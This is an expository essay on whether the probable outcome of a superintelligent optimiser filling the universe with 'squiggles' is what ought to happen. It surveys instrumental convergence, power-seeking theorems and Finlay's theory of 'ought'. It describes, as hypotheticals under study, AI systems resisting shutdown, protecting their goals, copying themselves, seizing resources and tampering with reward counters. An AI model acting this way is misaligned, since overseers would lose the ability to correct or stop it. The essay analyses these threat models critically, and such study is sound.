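# Whether the likely outcome of a future run by optimisers is the outcome that ought to happen

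## The question and the thought experiments behind it

Some people expect a powerful process, such as a superintelligent machine, natural selection or the market, to determine what the far future looks like. A few of them go further and hold that whatever the process will probably produce is what ought to happen. Whether that step is sound is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

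A thought experiment from the literature on artificial intelligence isolates the step from what will happen to what ought to happen. Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines as an intellect that greatly outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Its only aim is to fill the universe with "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes that are of no use to anyone. It turns the Earth into squiggles, then the other planets, then every star its probes can reach. No people remain, nor anything else that could enjoy or mind the result. Someone who foresees all this argues that if intelligence leads here, then this is what should happen, and human distaste for it is irrelevant.

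The remark joins a forecast to a verdict. Working out how the forecast could support the verdict takes a little vocabulary.

### Optimisers and their goals

An optimiser is an agent or process that pushes the world towards states that rank high on some measure. A chess program, for example, pushes the board towards positions in which it wins. The measure need not have any connection with what is worthwhile.

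The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, describes an extreme optimiser exactly enough to write down. Its utility function (the rule that gives each possible outcome a score) depends only on how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts. If the i-th paperclip lasts for tᵢ seconds, the score of a whole history of the universe is

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

A thousand paperclips that each last a minute score 60,000 in total, the same as one paperclip that lasts 60,000 seconds. The agent cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, so it picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Offered a sure 60,000 or a one-in-ten chance of a million, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected score is 100,000. The score does not include happiness, beauty or anyone's survival. Yudkowsky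 requires only that the agent always prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to produce the most paperclips, so it need not calculate perfectly.

A process is value-neutral if its chance of producing an outcome does not depend on whether that outcome is good. A fair lottery is value-neutral because the merits of the ticket holders do not affect the odds. The paperclip maximiser is also value-neutral, even though it pursues a single goal, because it would fill the universe with paperclips whether the result was good or bad.

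Most agents also want some things as a means to others. These are instrumental goals, while a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For somebody saving for a house, money is an instrumental goal, and the house may be one too if they ultimately want a settled life. Bostrom (2012) bases two claims on this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will*.

He calls one of them the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.) By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the decimals of pi. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack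 the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily engineers could give a system the goal they had chosen. Philosophers dispute the thesis, mainly over what a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to know about morality.

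His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his account, they would seek to model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, behave as rational economic agents, prevent tampering with that utility function or with whatever measures their success, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

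Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which is based on the paper, he claims that without very careful design even this robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. He says it would also try to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources. The robot's behaviour also depends on how its goal is worded. Suppose it counts its wins in an internal register. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible can stop playing and simply raise the number, but doing so wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

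Bostrom keeps the idea but objects to the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might hold in check. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people have good instrumental reasons to file one. His own list is self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. A squiggle maximiser has reason to pursue all five. It can make more squiggles next century if it still exists, and will do so only if it still wants them, so it has reason to protect both itself and its final goal. Bostrom considers protecting the goal in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program can copy itself and need not care which copy carries on. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy would all help it make more squiggles.

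The imagined case ends with every reachable star gone because the agent pursues resources. Bostrom argues that once an agent can build self-replicating probes, a single successful launch could in time colonise much of the observable universe, so the launch is worthwhile even if the agent places little value on the extra resources. A modest goal offers little protection, because an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring material for ever to check and recheck that it has made 32. He adds that an agent with powerful rivals, or without an easy way to expand, may not find it worthwhile to seize more.

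According to *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki entry on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors the forum LessWrong, a convergence claim covers most goals by default, but particular goals can be exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconducting cables, even if most other agents would find them useful. Convergence claims are also neither predictions about what any actual laboratory will build nor ethical claims, so whether a convergent means is good is a separate question.

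Together, the two theses explain how the squiggle universe could come about. A highly intelligent agent can have a pointless goal, and that goal can give it reason to take all available resources. Neither thesis gives a probability for this outcome, though later theorems about power-seeking are relevant to how likely it is.

### Paperclips and squiggles

In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky recalls that the paperclip thought experiment began as a reply to someone who asked what right people have to constrain minds smarter than themselves. This person thought such minds would create something very worthwhile, though nobody could say what it would be. Yudkowsky said he had a good deal of sympathy with the sentiment but disagreed about the facts. He feared that an AI picked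 at random and made far more powerful would end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function, whose maximum might happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Paperclips stood for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

That reply corrects the forecast of somebody who expects superintelligent minds to make something splendid and would be dismayed to get paperclips. The speaker in the squiggle case already knows that the result is squiggles and endorses it anyway, so the remaining disagreement is about value, and correcting the forecast won't change that speaker's mind.

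It is not quite certain who thought of the paperclip example first. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, he did. A participant in the forum discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* points to a message Yudkowsky wrote on 11 March 2003, and Bostrom published a paperclip scenario in the same year. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, has an entry on the subject. According to its edit history, editors credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list.

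The two men also used the example for different purposes. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a machine's goal system. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it begins to convert the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Many readers concluded from such stories that a machine will do exactly what its makers ask, and that the makers may ask for the wrong thing. Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the goal people gave the system misstated what they wanted.

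In Yudkowsky's version, the developers aim at something sensible, but their training methods give them only loose control over which goal the system acquires, and it acquires one that looks arbitrary from any human point of view. Specialists call this a failure of inner alignment. In October 2022 he complained publicly that the common reading, in which someone asks for paperclips, had replaced the one he intended. In the forum discussion that followed, one participant was puzzled that he had let the misreading stand for so long.

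The complaint helps explain why, by April 2023, editors had retitled the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. People make paperclips on purpose, so the old name suggests a factory and a careless order, while the new name doesn't suggest that anyone asked for the squiggles, which have no human use.

The change also makes the case a cleaner test of the inference from "probable" to "ought". When programmers misstate a goal, the result still bears some trace of a human purpose. If the goal is effectively random, it wasn't selected for its merits, and the universe that follows comes from a process that is value-neutral both in choosing the goal and in pursuing it.

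### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to pass without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He thought that this change needed an explanation, and that these writers did not give one. Yudkowsky, in the MIRI transcript, illustrates the point with the weather. The fact that it is cloudy outside does not by itself imply that one should not go for a walk. The conclusion follows only if one also accepts a rule such as "people should not go for walks when it is cloudy".

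Hume allows that a true premise may connect the facts with a conclusion about what ought to happen. He asks only that someone state this premise so that others can examine it. But Sam Harris, who hosted the podcast, told Yudkowsky that he considers the distinction between "is" and "ought" ultimately specious, though he granted that a system with a strange enough utility function could become more intelligent without acquiring good values.

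Philosophers disagree about what moral claims are, and therefore about what could make a connecting premise true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, so a universe of squiggles might be bad even if nobody were left to care. Subjectivists hold that a moral claim is true or false depending on the attitudes of the person who makes it. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some culture or group, and that there is no neutral standpoint for ranking these standards. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims mean to state objective moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so claims like "squiggles are bad" are false.

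With its missing step restored, the inference has this form:

1. Outcome X is the probable result of the process.
2. A bridge premise: some principle on which the probable result of such a process is what ought to happen.
3. Therefore X ought to happen.

The bridge premise has to give the probable outcome normative standing, which is the property of counting, by itself, as a reason to favour an outcome or to call it right. Given a suitable bridge premise the argument is valid, in the logician's sense that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. People who find the inference attractive rarely spell the premise out, but four candidates account for most of what they say:

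- The direction of evolution or of physics sets the standard. If natural selection or the laws of thermodynamics carry the world towards a certain state, then that state is the right one, and whatever brings it closer is progress.
- What all agents pursue is good. Here the convergent means of Omohundro and Bostrom become candidates for final goals, as the blogger Roko proposed in 2008.
- A superintelligence would discover what is right. A mind so much better than human minds at finding truths would find the moral truths as well and act on them, so the future it makes would be the best available guide to the future that ought to exist.
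- No outcome is objectively better than another. People use this premise mainly to remove the grounds for objecting to squiggles: if nothing is really better than anything else, then nobody is in a position to say that the universe has gone wrong.

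## What "probable" means when the goals are unknown

Premise 1 of the inference is that some outcome X is the probable result of the process. Somebody who knows an optimiser's final goal can try to work out the result directly. For example, a machine that scores histories by how long their paperclips last will make paperclips if it can. But people who predict a universe of squiggles expect a goal picked more or less at random, and don't usually claim to know it beforehand. Premise 1 therefore needs a probability distribution over the goals the optimiser might have. The orthogonality thesis doesn't provide one, since it is compatible with a strong tendency for intelligent machines to acquire one sort of goal rather than another.

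A forecaster can't derive the rule from ignorance either. Suppose the forecaster treats all goals on a list as equally likely. If the list is "paperclips" and "something else", paperclips get a probability of one half. If the forecaster splits "something else" into "staples" and "everything other than paperclips and staples", paperclips fall to one third, although nobody has learned anything about the machine. The forecaster might instead favour goals with short descriptions, but then the probabilities depend on the language used for the descriptions. Squiggles are a simpler goal than friendship in a language that has a short word for squiggles and no word for friendship. The entry on instrumental convergence at GreaterWrong makes its claim about what most utility functions imply relative to a "language and measure", meaning a way of writing goals down and a way of counting them.

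### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to say something precise about most goals without choosing a single distribution over them. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. The model has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which fixes the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, so a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

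They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it at a state s by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the expected total reward from s onwards under an optimal policy, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the power finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

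"Most" also has an exact meaning in the theorem. The numbers in any reward function can be shuffled among the states to produce other reward functions. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another action, if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of all its possible shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote.

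The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available after action B into a future available after action A, and that the agent can't reach those futures in any other way. Then whenever a reward function makes B strictly better, the same swap produces a reward function that makes A strictly better, so B can't be strictly better under more reward functions than A. If A also leads to further futures that would be best for some goal, then from some starting points A is strictly better under more reward functions than B.

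Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable version for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Such agents tend to end up in whichever region offers more places to settle. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but removing the scoring. Under most reward functions, the player does better by not immediately running into a ghost, because dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of places to settle.

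A small example shows what follows for premise 1. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, after which it can choose freely among 99 others. The rewards of the 100 end states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Therefore

P(shutting down is optimal) = 1/100 = 0.01

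P(continuing is optimal) = 99/100 = 0.99

But each of the 99 other end states also has a probability of only 0.01. If one of them is a universe of squiggles, the agent is as likely to shut itself down as to make squiggles. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that the agent won't shut itself down, with very little idea of which other end state it will reach.

Convergence therefore supports a forecast that an optimiser will gather resources, but leaves open what it will use them for. In a comparison from GreaterWrong, an explorer who finds metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet can infer that somebody built them for a purpose, but not whether they were for making cars or computers. The same entry includes an agent working for a flourishing civilisation of happy beings among those that would want to move matter and energy efficiently. Such an agent and a squiggle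 maximiser might look much alike while collecting stars.

### How far the counting goes

The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shuffled reward functions favour power-seeking, which is weaker than the 99 per cent in the example. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In a toy environment from the earlier paper, they raised the minimum share of shuffled reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. More symmetries give a stronger result, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

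Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems in complicated environments are rarely optimal and usually see only part of what is going on. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but do not prove this. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from somebody else. They note in a footnote that the vote gives every shuffled reward function equal weight, although some are more likely to occur than others. Designers generally try to specify a good reward, so the goals of real machines are not a fair sample of the shuffled ones.

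The philosopher David Thorstad directs his main criticism at this weighting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. In the example above, replacing the one shutdown state with 901 Dreamland states lowers the probability that continuing is optimal from 0.99 to 99/1000, or about 0.1.

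Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the theorem with two unattractive replies. One is that agents would choose Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to deal with agents that resist shutdown. The other is that a sensible agent would treat 901 ways of counting sheep as roughly one option. In that case, counting states was never a good guide to behaviour, which also casts doubt on the count of 99 ways to continue. The second reply seems more natural to me for most goals, but it requires a view about which differences an agent cares about, which is information about its goals.

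Thorstad argues that, even with the states fixed, we can learn little about an actual agent from shuffled reward functions. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle could swap those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the available acts greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to commit one, because the number of bad options played no part in forming their character.

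This is a strong objection to reading the vote as a probability, though it does not affect the mathematics. It is weaker where nobody has much control over how a machine acquires its goals, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind. Thorstad replies that training narrows the possibilities. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of what a system understands than of what it would do with real power.

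### Random desires and steering

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that Thorstad resists. He supposes that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random and asks what it would probably choose. "Random" here means that every possible world has the same expected desirability for Sia, that Sia is as likely to rate a world a given amount above that level as the same amount below it, and that how much it wants one world is independent of how much it wants the others. Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A.

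The 99 per cent in the example is consistent with this because the agent there can pick the best end state after continuing. Suppose instead that an agent which continues gets one of the 99 end states by lottery, and that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The expected reward of continuing is then the average of 99 draws, and the reward of shutting down is a single draw. Each is equally likely to be larger, so the probability of continuing falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The ability to choose later therefore accounts for the whole bias.

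Gallow finds this bias too. In one of his cases, Sia can take the prize on offer each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It will very probably wait on the first day, since it is comparing one prize with the best of all the others. He finds two further biases:

- With three or more acts available, Sia leans towards those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result has an expected utility that varies as much as Sia's desire for a single world. An act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds averages four draws, so its expected utility has only half the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). The more variable act comes out on top more often, and also at the bottom. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow gets probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The result assumes that Sia's desires follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.
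- Sia leans towards keeping its desires. If it changes them, the new desires will pick prize a; if it keeps them, it can still pick either a or b. So it compares one world with the better of two others. When all three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. A preference for acts that may lead to more choices favours the roulette. Technological discovery may leave more to chance, which would count against pursuing it. Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to spend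 his life trying to get it.

Gallow's last warning is that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it. Similarly, showing that an optimiser is more likely to seize the stars than to take up gardening doesn't show that it is likely to do either.

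His roulette game shows that survival and having open options don't always go together, but such cases are unusual. In most decisions, an agent that no longer exists has no further choices. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds on this point in replying to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. An agent has more power with one set than with another if the first contains everything in the second and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because a living agent can generally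 produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his results also show that agents will sometimes accept a cost or run a risk to become more powerful, which is a prediction about behaviour. On whether "more likely" is likely enough, he remarks that a fifty-fifty chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be worrying enough. That is a fair reply about what precautions to take, but it gives less support to premise 1, which requires the outcome to be probable and not merely alarming.

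Tarsney also proves a result that limits his own conclusion. No ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. His proof compares two positions in a world with n possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome and the others become equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. With ten outcomes, the choice looks like this:

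| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Tripling one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Content with only one of the ten | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 1/4, or 0.25 |

The numbers are the probabilities that the agent gets something it is content with. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't say which position "most" agents would prefer without knowing how common each kind is, so we still need a distribution over goals, a requirement Turner and colleagues seemed to have avoided.

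### Whether an optimiser keeps its goal

A forecast about the far future also depends on an assumption about how long goals last. If a squiggle maximiser lost interest in squiggles after a century, most of the universe might end up as something else. Bostrom and Omohundro expected advanced agents to protect their final goals, and Gallow's figure of 2/3 gives them some support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to protect their final goals.

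*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that there is no moment at which the supposed mistake happens. Rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. If a machine gives up the goal of making paperclips at noon, it makes none afterwards, but by then it has no end that this would frustrate, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. One might still criticise the machine for exchanging a good end for a worse one, but that would be a criticism of its ends, and the instrumental convergence thesis relies only on rationality about means. In an online discussion of the paper, a defender adds that an agent that believed paperclips were morally required might have a reason to remain loyal to them, but a thesis that doesn't assume moral realism can't rely on that reason.

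Critics reply that the machine must decide before noon, while its goal is still to make paperclips. It can predict that abandoning the goal will mean fewer paperclips, so a machine that maximises expected paperclips will keep the goal. Defenders of the argument accept that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it. They claim only that abandoning it isn't irrational, and say they aren't predicting what any particular machine will do.

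For premise 1, which is a prediction, the critics have the stronger case as long as the optimiser is the kind Yudkowsky defined, which judges every future by one fixed score. The argument matters more for systems that don't fit this definition as neatly. For example, an agent that cares only about the present moment has no instrumental reason to protect what it will want tomorrow. Forecasting the final state of a universe run by such agents requires probabilities for how their goals will change as well as for their initial goals.

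### Whether intelligence favours squiggles

If convergence leaves the end states equally likely, expecting squiggles in particular needs some other justification. One argument, debated on AI safety forums, appeals to compression. More intelligent systems find shorter ways of representing what they know, as a physicist replaces a long table of planetary positions with a few laws. An AI also has to represent its goals, and if the pressure towards shorter representations acts on those too, increasingly intelligent systems will drift towards very simple goals. Filling the universe with copies of one small shape is about as simple as a goal can be. The objects would be small for a separate reason. An agent that scores one point per object gets the most points from its materials by making each object as tiny as the definition allows.

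Opponents object that compressing a goal doesn't change it. When an agent learns better physics, it can restate its old goal in the new terms, just as someone who learns that water is H₂O still wants to drink it. They add that intelligent creatures represent more things, as well as representing each thing more briefly. A mouse has no account of calculus at all, and a dog seems to want more complicated things than a single-celled organism does. Proponents answer that goals and beliefs aren't sharply distinct. In people, wanting something is often close to believing that it would be good, and people simplify their moral views much as they simplify their theories.

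The objection about preservation seems to me the stronger of the two. The proponents' reply makes it plausible that some simplification happens, but it doesn't show that the simplification continues all the way to squiggles. People who simplify their moral views rarely end up wanting only one thing. The argument also faces the difficulty about language, since a goal that is short to state in one system of concepts can be long in another.

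Even people who take the scenario seriously give only rough estimates of its likelihood. One participant in these debates guessed there was a one in four chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, and thought this was probably not wrong by more than a factor of ten or a hundred. At one in four, a squiggle universe is a serious possibility but not the probable outcome, even if control fails.

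### One optimiser or many

These calculations all concern a single agent choosing among futures, so how well they predict the actual future depends on whether that agent has rivals. Tarsney considers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an expected-utility maximiser could do no better than to have absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If one machine had a good chance of gaining such power, the gaps in the ranking of lesser powers would matter much less. Almost any optimiser would have reason to seize control unless it was already confident of achieving most of its goal or would lose a great deal by trying.

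In a world of many powerful agents, nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing more power brings risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we may then learn relatively little from convergence about what agents will do. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. If friends ordering a pizza will all accept whatever any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents have conflicting goals and won't defer to each other, one can secure its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

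The two situations have different probable outcomes even if the agents' goals come from the same distribution. A single dominant optimiser can turn the universe into whatever scores highest on its own measure. When many optimisers compete, the outcome also depends on bargains, threats and differences in growth. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other diverts a little to making squiggles and grows by 9 per cent. If nothing limits either group, after a thousand years the first has more than nine thousand times the resources of the second. The likely future contains a great deal of whatever helps machines multiply, even if no machine wanted that for its own sake.

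However, competition needn't eliminate squiggle makers. A patient one could also reinvest everything and delay making squiggles until its rivals were no longer a danger. Competition would then control its behaviour for a very long time without changing its final goal. Whether fast growers or patient maximisers control the far future depends on how long the competition lasts and whether the agents can enforce an agreement to stop. The thought experiment with one superintelligence doesn't settle either question.

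### Forecasts that depend on choices

The probability also depends on what people choose to build. GreaterWrong's entry notes that builders might deliberately give a machine only a small, bounded task and a penalty for disturbing anything else. Most utility functions don't have these features, so building such a machine would take effort and might fail, but the design can still become common if people keep choosing it.

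A forecast of squiggles is therefore usually conditional. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a squiggle universe is 0.9 if a laboratory builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control its goals, and 0.1 if the laboratory waits until somebody does. An outsider who thinks the laboratory is equally likely to wait or go ahead puts the overall probability at 0.5. If the laboratory then commits to waiting, the probability falls to 0.1, although nothing about intelligence or the space of possible goals has changed. The people in the laboratory can't find out which future is probable before deciding what to do, because the probability depends partly on their decision.

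## The "ought" of prediction and the "ought" of value

Suppose the forecasters assign a probability of 0.7 to a universe of squiggles and 0.3 to a future in which people and other creatures flourish. Someone who accepts these figures can correctly say that the universe ought to end up as squiggles, in the same sense that a passenger with a timetable says the train ought to be here by now. A listener who takes this to mean that squiggles would be the better future has inferred a claim about value from a claim about probability, without a premise connecting the two.

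Logicians call this mistake equivocation, which means using a word in one sense in an argument's premises and in another in its conclusion. It is easy to spot when the outcome is plainly bad. For example, a doctor who says that an untreated tumour ought to have spread by now isn't recommending that it spread. The mistake is harder to spot when a superintelligence produces the outcome, because some people already half expect it to do the right thing.

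Many ordinary sentences allow both readings. *Oughts and Ends* (Finlay, 2021; first published 2009) gives the example "Kitty ought to be arriving soon". The speaker may mean that Kitty is likely to arrive, or that she has a duty to be punctual. On the predictive reading, the speaker claims only that her arrival is likely given certain information, which falls short of predicting it. The speaker may know something more, and so can add "but she won't" without contradiction.

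Most metaethicists think "ought" has separate predictive and normative meanings. If so, inferring that an outcome ought to happen because it is likely equivocates between the two. Finlay disagrees, and his theory offers the best chance of getting from the predictive use to the normative one through the meaning of the word alone.

### One meaning for both uses

Finlay starts from the verbs "must" and "may". Something must be so if it holds in every possible world (every complete way things could be) that fits certain circumstances. It may be so if it holds in at least one of them. "Ought" lies between the two, because whatever must be so ought to be so, and whatever ought to be so may be so, but neither step works in reverse. Finlay fills the gap with likelihood:

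*It ought to be that p* means that p is more likely, given circumstances C, than any relevant alternative.

The conversation determines the circumstances and the alternatives. For "it ought to rain tomorrow", the circumstances are roughly the evidence about the weather, and the only alternative is usually that it stays dry.

He then looks at what happens when a speaker adds a goal. "In order to earn money, you must have a job" sounds like advice, but "must" keeps its ordinary meaning: in every world that fits the circumstances and in which you earn money, you have a job. Finlay treats "ought" in the same way:

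*In order that e, it ought to be that p* means that p is more likely than any relevant alternative, given circumstances C and given that e comes about.

Here e is an end, which for Finlay can be any possible outcome, whether or not anyone wants it. His main example is Max, who is on the run. If Max is more likely to escape by mingling with the crowd than by doing anything else, then he ought to do so in order to evade arrest. Someone can agree with this and still hope the police catch him. In the same sense, a murderer who wants to avoid detection ought to use poison.

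Finlay thinks moral claims depend on an end that the speaker usually leaves unstated. "Citizens ought not to condone torture" might be short for a claim about what citizens ought to do in order that innocent people not suffer. By leaving out the end, the speaker talks as if everybody already shared it, which puts pressure on those who don't. A parent does something similar by saying "Nobody in this family belches at dinner." Finlay also thinks his definition passes G. E. Moore's "open question" test, the usual challenge to definitions of moral words in non-moral terms.

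### Squiggles and flourishing in numbers

Without an end, Finlay's "ought" favours squiggles, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3. Now take the end "lives go well". Suppose it has a probability of 0.01 given squiggles, in case the machine spares a few happy creatures somewhere, and 0.9 given flourishing. The definition asks how likely each future is, given that lives go well. To find out, we multiply each future's starting weight by the probability that lives go well in it, and then divide by the total. If the two futures start with equal weights,

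P(flourishing, given that lives go well) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.455 ≈ 0.99

Squiggles get the other 0.01. So flourishing ought to happen in order that lives go well, even though, as a prediction, squiggles ought to happen. The two claims are consistent, and "ought" means the same in both.

The equal weights aren't the forecaster's 0.7 and 0.3. With these figures it would make little difference which we used, but a more confident forecast shows why Finlay needs equal weights:

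| Starting weights: squiggles, flourishing | Squiggles, given that lives go well | Flourishing, given that lives go well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the last row, squiggles would be what ought to happen for lives to go well, even though lives would have only a one in a hundred chance of going well if squiggles happened. The only reason would be that squiggles were so likely to begin with.

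Finlay avoids this result by leaving out how likely each option is to be chosen. Advisers want to know which option would best serve the end, and the odds that somebody will take it are irrelevant to that. A heavy smoker who will almost certainly carry on smoking still ought to stop in order to see her grandchildren grow up. In a later paper, *'Ought'*, Finlay calls this "symmetry of choice" and compares it to Kant's idea that people who are deliberating have to regard themselves as free to take any available option. If all the options are treated as equally likely to be chosen, those probabilities cancel out, and the option that is most likely given the end is the one that makes the end most likely.

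This defence works well if a laboratory is choosing between a machine that would make squiggles and one that would make a flourishing civilisation. It is less clear what justifies equal weights when nobody chooses the outcome. Daan Evers's *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons* (2010) raises a related difficulty. Some things are hard to do however determined a person is, so Finlay suggested to Evers that the theory should treat success at each option as equally likely. But then "you ought to win the lottery" has to be assessed as though winning were far more likely than it is. One can reply that the sentence is false, and that at most you ought to try to win. This reply doesn't suit "everybody ought to win the lottery some time", which may express a thought about what would be good and needn't sound false.

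Evers considers this a slight worry, because listeners can take the sentence loosely, as a wish that everyone have some good luck. The worry is more serious for claims about the far future, many of which concern outcomes that nobody will choose. A defender of Finlay can still give such outcomes equal weights, but can't justify this by appealing to a deliberating person's freedom. The natural justification is that an outcome's likelihood doesn't affect how good it is. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement about value, and it directly contradicts anyone who argues from "probable" to "ought".

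### When the end drops out

A further problem for any theory of such claims is detaching, which means inferring B from "if A, then B" and A. If Max wants to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd. He does want to evade arrest. It seems to follow that he ought to mingle with the crowd, even if he is guilty and ought to give himself up. By the same reasoning, any goal, however foolish or wicked, would justify the means to it. A squiggle maximiser, for example, ought to take the stars because it wants squiggles.

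Finlay gives several reasons why this doesn't follow on his theory. The condition in his definition is that the end comes about, so facts about what Max or the machine wants don't satisfy it. If we somehow learned that lives will go well and dropped the words "in order that lives go well", we would be left with "flourishing ought to happen", with no end attached. On Finlay's definition, that means only that flourishing is the likeliest future, which is why he calls a detached "ought" merely probabilistic. He adds that even the probability holds only relative to the condition, so strictly speaking nobody can detach the "ought".

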